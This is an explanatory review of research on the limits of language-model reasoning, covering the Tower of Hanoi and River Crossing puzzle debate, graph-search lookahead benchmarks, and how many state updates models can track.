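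In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models failed at about the same number of disks. Supplying the method should have helped if the models had been struggling to work it out. They either knew it already or could not follow it for long enough, or both.

Critics objected that models have seen the Tower of Hanoi's solution many times, so providing it adds nothing. The researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again found no real improvement. But this second test is weaker than it sounds, because the method they provided was a search in which the model tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. Carrying out that search step by step takes far more work than listing the moves of a known solution.

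### Did the models run out of room?

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of the paper's objections was that the larger puzzles needed more text than the models could produce.

The first version of the reply assumed that models had to write out the full list of moves again at every step, which would use up the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models usually write the list only once, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. At about 10 tokens per move, the list takes 2,550 tokens for eight disks and about 41,000 for 12. It first exceeds the limit at 13 disks, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well below that number.

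The corrected reply argues instead that models cut their answers short. It quotes a model's output from someone else's replication, which said that the pattern continues but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Some failures on large puzzles probably happened this way, but a shortened list contains only legal moves up to the point where it stops. A lack of room does not explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found, the first of which usually came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and within about the first 100 moves with ten.

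In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted a seven-disk puzzle with thinking mode off. At move 23, it tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It then wrote about 40 more invalid lines and ended at move 63 with the false claim that all the disks had reached the goal. A correct solution takes at least 127 moves.

Two later studies tested the output explanation directly. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently at about eight disks and above.

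This is good evidence that a limit on output length did not cause the failures, but weaker evidence for their broader conclusion that the models' reasoning breaks down on complex positions. Splitting 255 moves into short batches does not reduce the number of moves, so a constant error rate would produce the same failures. They compared Gemini's results with results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 that they estimated from Apple's graphs. Without Gemini's score on the undivided puzzle, the experiment cannot show whether splitting it up helped.

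In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (October 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. They stopped at eight disks to avoid the dispute over output length, and allowed 30,000 tokens per answer. No answer reached that limit, but accuracy still fell to near zero as they added disks. The reasoning models did better than the standard ones but eventually failed too.

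### One move at a time

Su and colleagues then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 an outside program that kept track of the disks. The model made one move per turn, the program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position, and the prompt included the full history of the game. The models started failing at a smaller number of disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, which suggests that remembering where the disks were was not the difficulty.

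The models failed by going in circles, often returning to earlier positions and repeating what they had done before. At eight disks, this happened about 40% of the time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw something similar when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns. The pair struggled with as few as four disks, mostly making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

One likely reason is that a model writing the solution from the start can follow a familiar, regular pattern, while a model given a position partway through has to work out which part of the plan comes next. After one poor but legal move, it may also be in a position that isn't in the standard solution.

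These interactive results deserve less weight than the single-answer ones. Su and colleagues ran each model only once per setting and did not include R1 or the thinking version of Claude in the interactive test. The test shows that keeping track of the disks was not the standard models' only problem, but not whether a reasoning model would have used the extra information better.

### River crossings with no solution

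Lawsen's clearest valid criticism concerned River Crossing. Apple's original tests used a three-person boat for all puzzles with more than three pairs, which made those with six or more pairs impossible to solve. The models scored zero on these impossible puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point and now report only puzzles with up to five pairs. They replied that their main finding still holds because most models had already failed at three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution. They are right. Including the impossible puzzles exaggerated the range of sizes at which models failed, but removing them does not change the size at which the failures began.

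Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and giving the model ten attempts at each. It reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. They present this as a striking success, since the solution takes up to 200 correct moves.

The puzzle is much easier than its size suggests. With a four-person boat, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeating until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the safety rule never matters. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences work and pairs have to split up. It also used the most tokens on those puzzles.

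It had little difficulty with a two-person boat, which can carry at most three pairs across. R1's failure at three pairs therefore probably reflects that model's limits rather than those of reasoning models in general.

### Listing the moves or writing the program

Lawsen also objected to the grading, because a solution to a large puzzle may be 10,000 tokens long and one wrong token can make it fail. Even a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right would produce a perfect answer of that length only 37% of the time, and a model that gets 99.9% right would almost never do so.

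Lawsen therefore asked models for a short program that prints the solution to a 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen notes that there were too few trials for a firm result.

The result is believable because the program is a standard textbook exercise. It shows that the models could state the method, which they may have recalled from training, but not that they could carry it out, since the computer running the program does that. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar argument for excluding tools, because they wanted to test whether models could follow the steps themselves.

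The two sides' experiments agree more than their titles suggest. Apple found that supplying the method did not help, and Lawsen found that the models could already write it down. Both results point to execution as the main difficulty on this puzzle. Grading full move lists is the right way to measure maximum reliable depth, because that measure concerns how many steps a model can complete, but it is a poor way to judge whether a model understands the puzzle.

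### Move counts across different puzzles

Lawsen also objected to measuring difficulty by the number of moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, a fixed rule gives the next move. In Blocks World, finding a solution is easy, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases. Apple's original prompt asked for the shortest sequence, although the grader accepted any valid one, so models may have tried to solve a harder problem than necessary. The revised paper's prompt omits the word "minimum".

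The evidence strongly supports this objection. The models Apple tested solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves more than half the time, but failed on River Crossing puzzles of 11 moves. If the error rate per move is constant, a score below 5% on the 11-move puzzles means a per-move accuracy below 76%. R1's score on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi implies 99.3%, so a move in one puzzle is not equivalent to a move in the other.

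Slips accumulating over a long answer also can't explain the River Crossing failures. In an example that Shojaee and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking had to get just two actor-agent pairs across. It rejected several legal plans because it misjudged who was on which bank. It then misapplied the rule itself, accepting a five-move plan that left an actor with the other actor's agent.

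Shojaee and colleagues agree that move counts can't be used to compare different puzzles, and say they use the counts mainly to track a model's performance within one puzzle. They suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models have had less practice with them.

An experiment with very small models separates some of these factors. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, trained models on all four puzzles at sizes 1 to 7 and tested them at sizes 8 to 10. The best model, a pretrained T5 with 60 million parameters, solved 81% of the larger Blocks World puzzles. It solved none of the larger Tower of Hanoi or River Crossing puzzles, and its few successes in Checker Jumping came when the checkers were already in place.

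Mannem and colleagues point to two advantages of Blocks World. A model can check whether a move is legal by looking at the top of one stack, whereas in River Crossing it has to check everyone's position after each trip. Solutions in Blocks World also grow slowly with the number of blocks.

Their Tower of Hanoi result is weaker evidence, because the training and validation data contained only 42 such puzzles, compared with 549 for Blocks World. The small model could not solve even two disks, while the large reasoning models did better on this puzzle than on River Crossing. Performance therefore depends on both the puzzle's structure and the model's training data.

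### What the published version changed

In response to the criticism, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river crossings and dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, leaving only sizes whose move lists fit within the token limit. They also added the Checker Jumping test with a supplied method, and the NeurIPS version compares another pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

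They also tested whether random token choice caused the failures. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick the most likely token. R1 then failed at eight disks, one fewer than before. In Blocks World, it failed at four blocks, where it had previously solved 44.1% of the puzzles. Random choice was therefore not the main cause. A steady error rate is still possible, because the most likely token can be wrong.

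The published abstract still describes the main conclusion as a "complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain complexity. That accurately describes the scores for the tested models and puzzles. Whether the collapse also suggests that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier depends on why the scores fell.

### A steady build-up of mistakes

R1's results on the Tower of Hanoi fit a constant error rate well. Its 18.2% success rate at eight disks implies a per-move accuracy of 99.3%, which predicts a success rate of about 3% at nine disks. At that rate, all 25 attempts would fail about 43% of the time, so the drop from 18% to zero doesn't require a change in how the model was working.

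Early mistakes can happen without a collapse. At 99.3% accuracy per move, half of all attempts go wrong within about the first 100 moves, however long the full solution is. This could explain why the first error came so long before the end of the solution, which surprised Shojaee and colleagues. They also report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. A constant error rate would often produce such differences between single attempts, but a consistent difference over many attempts would mean that extra disks made each move harder.

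Claude's results may be harder to explain with a constant error rate. If Claude was among the models that solved more than half of the 100-move puzzles, a constant rate predicts that it would solve at least 17% of the eight-disk puzzles, but the solutions in its reasoning were almost never right at that size. Its error rate may have risen with the number of disks or the length of the answer.

Raju and Netrapalli designed a cleaner test that kept the number of disks at ten and changed only the number of requested moves. They labelled the disks in random order so that models could not copy a memorised list. They also supplied a rule that gives the disk for each move directly. When the move number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right, gives the disk's rank from smallest to largest. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest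 disk.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did not have to work out a plan, but their accuracy still collapsed as the list got longer. The decline followed the plateau curve described earlier, and Raju and Netrapalli conclude that accumulated random errors caused it, not a failure of reasoning.

The test makes that explanation more likely, since the puzzle never got larger, but a good fit cannot prove what happens inside the model. The constant-error formula fitted these results poorly, so the calculations above are best read as rough checks. Still, they show that a fall to zero over one or two disks is weak evidence of a sudden breakdown, whichever error curve is right.

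### Newer models

The most recent comparison is the April 2026 study *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, which tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three other models on nine puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, every model solved the two easiest levels, and some began to fail at the third. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the fourth.

GPT-5 Pro's failure there was unusual, because the model lasted longer than any other on Checker Jumping. It and Gemini 3 Pro also remained reliable on River Crossing, while the other models often failed from the second level onward. Since the best model differed between puzzles, it is hard to speak of a single limit on long sequences of moves.

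The study reports these results by difficulty level instead of number of disks, so they cannot be compared directly with Apple's. It also kept the token limit fixed as puzzles got harder and counted incomplete or unreadable answers as collapses, so some of the failures at higher levels could be answers that stopped too soon, the problem Lawsen raised.

No one seems to have published scores by number of disks for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or the stronger models released since. The puzzle could still be a useful test for them. A 12-disk solution fits in about 41,000 tokens, and a model with a constant error rate per move would need to get 99.98% of moves right to solve it half the time.

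## How far ahead can models search a graph?

The reasoning models of 2025 could usually find a route through a plain list of links until they had to look about 100 to 200 links ahead. When researchers rewrote the same problems as if-then rules in English, the models began to fail at about 16 to 32 links ahead. These models score nearly 100% on an older test, but it requires looking fewer than two links ahead on average, so those scores are almost no evidence of how far ahead the models can search.

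### Links, rules and lookahead

Graph connectivity is a graph search task in which a model has to say whether a list of links contains a route from one point to another, or write out the route. If the links run only one way, each works like a rule "if A then B", so finding a route is the same as finding a proof.

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six points and five links. The rules in the example use invented words, which the table replaces with ordinary ones.

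| Link | Rule |
|---|---|
| 5 → 4 | Bakers get up early |
| 4 → 1 | People who get up early go to bed early |
| 5 → 3 | Bakers own an oven |
| 3 → 6 | People who own an oven have a warm kitchen |
| 2 → 3 | Potters own an oven |

The task is to get from 5 to 6, or to prove that a baker has a warm kitchen. The first round of breadth-first search reaches 4 and 3. Neither is the goal, but either might lead to it. The second round reaches 1, a dead end, and 6, the goal. The path to 6 goes through 3, so the right first move is 3. The lookahead is 2 because the search took two rounds to identify that move.

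Suppose that the goal lies another 100 links beyond 6, in a single line. The search can stop after the third round, when every remaining route runs through 3, so the lookahead is 3 even though the goal is 102 links away. If the link from 5 to 4 is also missing, there is only one possible first move, so the lookahead is 1 however long the path is. Lookahead measures only how hard it is to choose the next step, so a model that has to write out the whole route can still go wrong on a long path with a lookahead of 1.

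### Near-perfect scores on NLGraph

The best-known comparison across generations uses NLGraph, a set of graph problems whose hard connectivity problems have 26 to 35 points. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the set and tested text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, on it. Rameshkumar and colleagues later ran newer models on the same data.

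| Model | What it had to give | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no examples | Yes or no | 63% |
| text-davinci-003, chain of thought | Yes or no | 77% |
| text-davinci-003, most common answer of five chains of thought | Yes or no | 83% |
| GPT-4o | The path | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | The path | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The path | 96% |
| o3-mini | The path | 99% |

GPT-4o was probably no worse at searching graphs than text-davinci-003. Guessing gets 50% on a yes/no question, so a score of 83% drops to about 66% after correcting for guessing. A model that has to write out a path gains much less from guessing. The clearest improvement is from DeepSeek-V3 to its reasoning counterpart, R1, which cut the error rate from 21% to 4%.

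These problems are large but shallow. In a random graph with *N* points, where any two points are linked with probability *p*, the average distance between two points is roughly:

(ln *N* − 0.577) / ln(*pN*) + 0.5

The hard problems have at least 26 points and a *p* of at least 0.3, so the average distance is at most about 1.8 links. Lookahead can't exceed the distance to the goal, so the average lookahead is also at most about 1.8. A model could score 99% on such problems without being able to search five links ahead.

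Wang, Feng and colleagues also found signs that text-davinci-003 was using a shortcut. Points that appear often in the list of links are more likely to be connected, so a model can do well by counting mentions. To test this, they asked whether the two ends of a long chain were connected, which they are even though each end appears only once in the list. Accuracy with chain of thought fell from 85% on ordinary problems to 41% on the chains. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no examples, the model scored 92.5% on the chains. However, the right answer to every chain question was "yes". On a second set, where the right answer was always "no", the model scored 52.5% with the same prompt, so the prompt may just have made it more inclined to say "yes".

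### Chains of equal variables

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how accuracy varies with the number of links in a chain of equalities. Models are told that certain pairs of variables are equal and asked whether another pair must be equal too. For example, inferring *a* = *c* from *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* has depth 2. This is graph connectivity with links that run both ways.

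With 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking got 4.4% of questions wrong at depth 1, about 58% at depth 2 and about 85% at depth 3. The researchers describe the 85% error rate as near random, but random answers would be wrong only half the time. The right answer is always "yes" when a chain exists, so V3.2 must have answered "no" for most pairs without a direct link. Its errors show that it couldn't find the chains, but the 85% makes its reasoning look worse than it was relative to a model that guesses.

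DeepSeek-R1 got 0.04% of questions wrong at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. That is about a 20-fold increase, whereas a constant error rate per link would have slightly more than doubled the errors. If errors kept growing at the observed pace, the model would get half the questions wrong by about depth 13. The same version of R1 did much better than that on Rameshkumar and colleagues' graphs, so the growth probably slows.

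R1's error rate also depended on the number of statements. R1 made most of its errors near the point where each variable is in about one statement on average, which is where the longest chains appear. With few statements, most variables are not connected at all, and with many, most are only a link or two apart. With 200 variables, the error rate near that point rose above 10%, although each error rate is based on only 100 questions.

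Newer reasoning models made fewer mistakes. With 144 variables, the highest error rate at any density was about 3.4% for R1 and about 1% for both GPT-5-mini and the thinking version of V3.2. These rates are low, but most of the questions were shallow.

### DeepRD: looking up to 800 links ahead

Rameshkumar and colleagues built the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD) to test much greater lookaheads. It has 2,220 problems, most with a lookahead of 2 to 800 and with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches leaving the starting point. To make a problem, a program:

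1. lays down a path of the chosen length from the start to the goal;
2. adds false trails of about the same length, so that a short search can't rule them out;
3. attaches more points at random, undoing any addition that would change the lookahead;
4. shuffles the numbers of the points and checks that only one route reaches the goal.

They tested R1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole path was valid. Accuracy fell abruptly for all four, but at higher lookaheads for the two reasoning models, R1 and o3-mini, than for the standard ones. The drop came at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and sooner when there were many branches. They ran OpenAI's larger o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it scored 10% with two branches and 0% with more.

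Each combination of lookahead and number of branches has only ten problems. A model that scores zero out of ten could still have a true accuracy of up to about 30%, so the broad decline is more reliable than any single point on the curve.

The effect of more branches is also hard to separate from the effect of a longer input. A graph with a lookahead of 100 needs about 200 points if it has two branches and about 1,600 if it has 16. With more branches, a model has more wrong turns to rule out, but it also has to find each link in a much longer list.

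Another set of problems had no branches. Each was a single chain of 2 to 1,536 links, listed in shuffled order, so the model only had to keep finding the next link. All the models did much better on these than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still fell quickly on the longest chains. When the links were listed in path order, every model scored nearly 100%.

Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning, not output length, limits the models. The ordered lists rule out output length as the limit, since the answer is equally long whether or not the list is ordered. But a model can copy from an ordered list, so the result also suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding one line among hundreds. In most of the failed attempts the researchers read, R1 had overlooked a link in the list.

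### The same graphs in English

Rameshkumar and colleagues then turned each graph into if-then sentences about a person with invented attributes. They asked only for the next step of the proof, to make the answers easy to grade. R1 and o3 began to fail at a lookahead between 10 and 64, with the steepest drop at about 16 to 32, even though giving the next step should have been easier than writing the whole path.

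| Form of the problem | What the model had to give | Lookahead at which reasoning models dropped |
|---|---|---|
| List of numbered links | The whole path | About 100 to 200 |
| If-then sentences in English | The next step | About 16 to 32 |

The graphs were the same, so the difference must come from the wording, the length of the text or the question. The sentences take up far more text than pairs of numbers, and they express the same kind of rule in eight ways. Asking for one step may also have led models to answer before they had finished searching.

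On problems in English with few branches, accuracy levelled off at about the rate a model would get by picking its first step at random, which is half with two branches and a quarter with four. These nonzero scores therefore aren't a sign of remaining skill. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy on these problems, but it wrote fewer than ten tokens per answer and was probably guessing.

Wording also mattered in the study by Zheng, Wu and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3.2 made fewer errors when they described the equal variables as connected points in a graph than when they described them in terms of logic. The limit can't be a fixed number of deductions that a model can make, because it changes with how the problem is described.

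### Newer models and longer texts

DeepRD's results stop at o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on links between real scientific papers. The model reads about 200,000 tokens of reference lists mixed with unrelated text or with further groups of papers. It then has to say whether a series of citations in either direction connects one paper to another. All the papers in the series are recent, so the models are unlikely to remember the links from training.

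Tran and Saparov count the papers on the route, so their depth of 16 means 15 links. They also add false trails of the same length at both ends, so a model can't take a shortcut by searching backwards from the goal.

On yes/no questions at depths of 16 and 32, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than guessing, because it answered "no" almost every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the strongest model. Averaged over yes/no, multiple-choice and counting questions, its accuracy was 83–87% up to depth 16 and 59% at depth 32. Each setting had at most 100 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

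These depths are well below 100, but they don't show that models got worse after R1. A DeepRD problem with two branches and a lookahead of 100 can fit in a few hundred short lines. In GraphNIAH, the relevant citations are spread over a text as long as several novels, and each connected group has 100 to 250 papers and many side branches.

An extra experiment suggests why models so often answered "no". GPT-5.6 Luna, another model in the same family, got 68% of multiple-choice questions right when the answer had to be one of four papers. Tran and Saparov then added a fifth option, "none of these", which was never correct. Luna's accuracy fell to 14%, and it wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash still got 97%. Luna could evidently find many of the routes, but it stopped searching sooner when it could answer "none of these". A yes/no test can therefore understate how far a model can search.

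Other graph tests from 2026 also show accuracy falling on larger problems, or large gaps between models, but they don't control lookahead. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026), the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b solved 68% of problems in at least one of several attempts when graphs had 31 to 50 points, and 24% when they had 121 to 160. In *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*, Buntz (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 80 and GPT-5.5 scored 45.4 on GraphWalks, a test of graph search in long texts, but calls the comparison soft.

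### Do larger models look further ahead?

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers from scratch to choose the next point on a route without writing any intermediate steps. Models trained on ordinary random graphs did poorly at larger lookaheads, because these graphs, like those in NLGraph, almost always have a lookahead of 1 or 2. A model trained on an even mix of lookaheads up to 20 was nearly perfect on graphs with up to 41 points. Another model, trained on lookaheads up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but none larger.

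The researchers examined the trained models to work out how the models searched. For each point, the model stores the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges overlapping sets. For example, if 1 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 5, the next layer records that 1 leads to 5. The distance covered by these sets can double at every layer, so a few more layers should allow a much longer search.

Models were less likely to learn to search graphs as the graphs grew. Making the models larger did not help them learn reliably, and neither did training them to write out their search step by step. Saparov and colleagues concluded that increasing model size alone would not produce robust search. They were extrapolating a long way from small models trained only on search problems, and they acknowledged that much larger models or a different training method might do better.

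A different training method let models search further ahead. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) started with short lookaheads and raised the maximum only once a model had mastered the current level. The small pretrained model Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% on problems with lookaheads up to 256. When it was trained with the same amount of computation but with all the difficulties mixed from the start, it got 45%, about what it would get by guessing between two branches.

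Model size now helped as well. Among four models that differ mainly in size, the larger ones reached greater lookaheads, up to 133 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The earlier finding therefore applies to one way of training small models from scratch, not to transformers in general.

A mathematical result also suggests that the obstacle is learning to search, not the network's design. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ links ahead before choosing a step, so ten layers are enough for 129 links. A sufficiently wide transformer with only two layers can search any graph if it writes out its search and backtracks from dead ends. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that ordinary training would find them in a large language model.

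### How much lookahead do real problems need?

Rameshkumar and colleagues measured lookahead in large real-world datasets, including general knowledge, citations between papers and interactions between drugs. If every pair of points counts as a possible question, about 99% of the questions in most of these datasets need a lookahead of 100 or less. The reasoning models of 2025 could therefore search far enough for the great majority of such questions. But one question, about the asteroids discovered between two others, takes 177 steps to answer from Wikidata, an online database of facts.

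Branching may be a more frequent problem. About a quarter of the points in each collection have more than seven outgoing links, and some have thousands, while points in DeepRD's graphs have at most 16.

Rameshkumar and colleagues also applied their analysis to NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, treating the number of lines in each proof as its lookahead. Half of the proofs have more than about 16 lines and a quarter have more than about 32, which would put many of them beyond the point where models failed on the English problems. This comparison is too pessimistic, because the number of lines measures the length of a proof, not how far ahead someone must look to choose the next line. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, rarely failed on Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proofs of similar length.

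## How many updates can models track in a changing state?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, models could track anywhere from fewer than five updates to more than 2,000. Some of this range comes from differences between models, but a single model can also track ten times as many updates on one task as on another.

Take a state-tracking problem in which *a* starts at 4 and *b* at 7:

| Operation | *a* | *b* |
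|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 7 |
| Add *b* to *a* | 11 | 7 |
| Swap *a* and *b* | 7 | 11 |
| Subtract 3 from *b* | 7 | 8 |
| Add *b* to *a* | 15 | 8 |

The final value of *a* depends on all four operations, so the problem has depth 4. Because the operations come in a fixed order, the model doesn't have to search for the right steps. If it gets the answer wrong, it had trouble carrying them out.

### Keeping a running total

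Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a value from −99 to 99. The researchers then named words from the list, and the model had to keep a running total of their values. In one example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the total after both is 57. "Doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) then bring it down to −39. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

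The first experiment used seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers named one word per turn, and the model had to reply with the new total straight away. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

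Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although the task requires no more knowledge than a small model has. Taking the most common of several answers from a smaller model improved its accuracy only slightly.

The models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers when they did either task alone. When the researchers supplied each number and the model only had to add it to the total, accuracy declined slowly over many turns. It fell much faster when the model also had to look up the number. The main difficulty was therefore keeping the total correct while doing another task.

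Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found something similar with an even simpler record. Qwen3-8B processed 400 ledger entries one at a time, without thinking, and had to number each reply. It made no numbering errors in 20 runs. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each entry, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, but the extra text had no clear effect on how well the model processed the entries.

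### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To find out why accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation lowered accuracy. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect, in which a model's earlier errors lead to more errors, self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text in the way it has been going.

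Very large standard models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct. They became less accurate when their history contained mistakes, so increasing model size solved the problem of length but not self-conditioning.

Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in puzzles about reordering a list. Models made an error on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and on 8.9% of steps that followed an error. This is weaker evidence than the results from editing the history, because here errors would also cluster if some puzzles were harder than others.

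Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct answer instead of continuing a pattern, or that leaving each turn's reasoning out of the history on later turns may have helped.

Removing earlier reasoning can also hurt performance. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss worked through MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short fingerprint, using 196 tool calls that each depended on the one before. It succeeded when its earlier reasoning stayed in the context, but its success rate fell sharply when that reasoning was removed. The model used its reasoning as working memory, whereas in the running-total test the current total was already in the visible answers.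 Because the model had tools, the 196 calls don't show how many steps it could complete without them.

Self-conditioning can't explain why the models' horizons were so short, because it starts only after the first mistake, when the run has already failed. It matters more in tasks where a model can recover from an error, since it makes recovery less likely. In its ledger, for example, Serval changed the number in one of the model's replies to be 10 too high, and the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. But when Serval repeated the correct count before each later entry, the model returned to it within two steps.

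### More than 2,000 updates in one answer

In a second test, Sinha and colleagues named all the words at once and asked only for the final total. They searched for the largest number of words a model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. The last column shows the constant error rate that would produce each result.

| Reasoning model | Words added at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
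| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Standard models that had to answer immediately handled six words at most. DeepSeek-V3 failed with four, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, handled more than 100. Prompting standard models to write out their steps also helped a lot.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, report a similar effect across 18 models. Without written steps, the models got 84.9% of single-step arithmetic problems right but only 31.7% of problems with three to seven updates. None scored above 10% with 50 updates or more. When prompted to write out their steps and allowed more text, the models got 88.0% of the three-to-seven-update problems right. Most of that gain came from the instructions rather than the longer text limit.

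The table shows the size of the gaps more reliably than the exact limits, because Sinha and colleagues used only 20 to 50 runs for each of these models. A model that gets 16 of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the order of Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 could easily be reversed.

The 2,176 updates also require a depth of far less than 2,176, because numbers can be added in any order. A model could sum them in pairs, then sum the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 12 rounds. In theory, a transformer can add a list of any length in a fixed number of layers without writing anything down, although the standard models evidently had not learned to.

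Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test by having models multiply sequences of 2×2 matrices (small grids of four numbers). The order of multiplication matters, and theorists generally believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of every length. Models that answered immediately couldn't multiply even two matrices. Models that wrote out their reasoning got much further, so written steps help with more than addition.

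### Variables, grids and alliances

Chapra and colleagues compared three kinds of record in the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark, published in June 2026. Each problem has 5 to 50 updates, with 40 trials at each length.

- In the symbolic task, the model tracks seven variables, which hold different digits. An operation may shift all the values along by one place or set one variable to another plus a number.
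- In the grid task, the model tracks the numbers 1 to 9 in a 3×3 grid. The operations rotate the grid, swap its corners or shift a row.
- In the social task, the model tracks relations among ten agents. Each update adds an alliance or a rivalry, and the model must then work out every other relation that follows from it.

The next table shows the 50% horizons implied by the per-step accuracies that Chapra and colleagues fitted to the results.

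| Model | Symbolic | Grid | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek's standard chat model | 15 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13.5 | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.6 | 1.5 | Too low to estimate |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5 | 1.9 | Too low to estimate |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is about 11 times as long on the symbolic task as on the social one. It lasted more than three times as long as any other model on the symbolic task, but did no better than Gemini or DeepSeek on the grid task.

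The observed scores broadly support Claude's figures. Claude still got 55% of the symbolic problems right with 50 updates, the most in the test. On the grid, its accuracy was 58% with five updates and 25% with ten.

The DeepSeek figure is much less reliable. The model got 38% of symbolic problems right with five updates, but 53% with 20. Counting only depths before accuracy first falls below 50% would make its maximum reliable depth less than 5, not 15.

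A social update involves more work than the others. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a single new alliance can change the relations in many of those pairs. Five updates may therefore require dozens of deductions, so a model with a horizon below five updates may still be able to make five or more deductions in a row.

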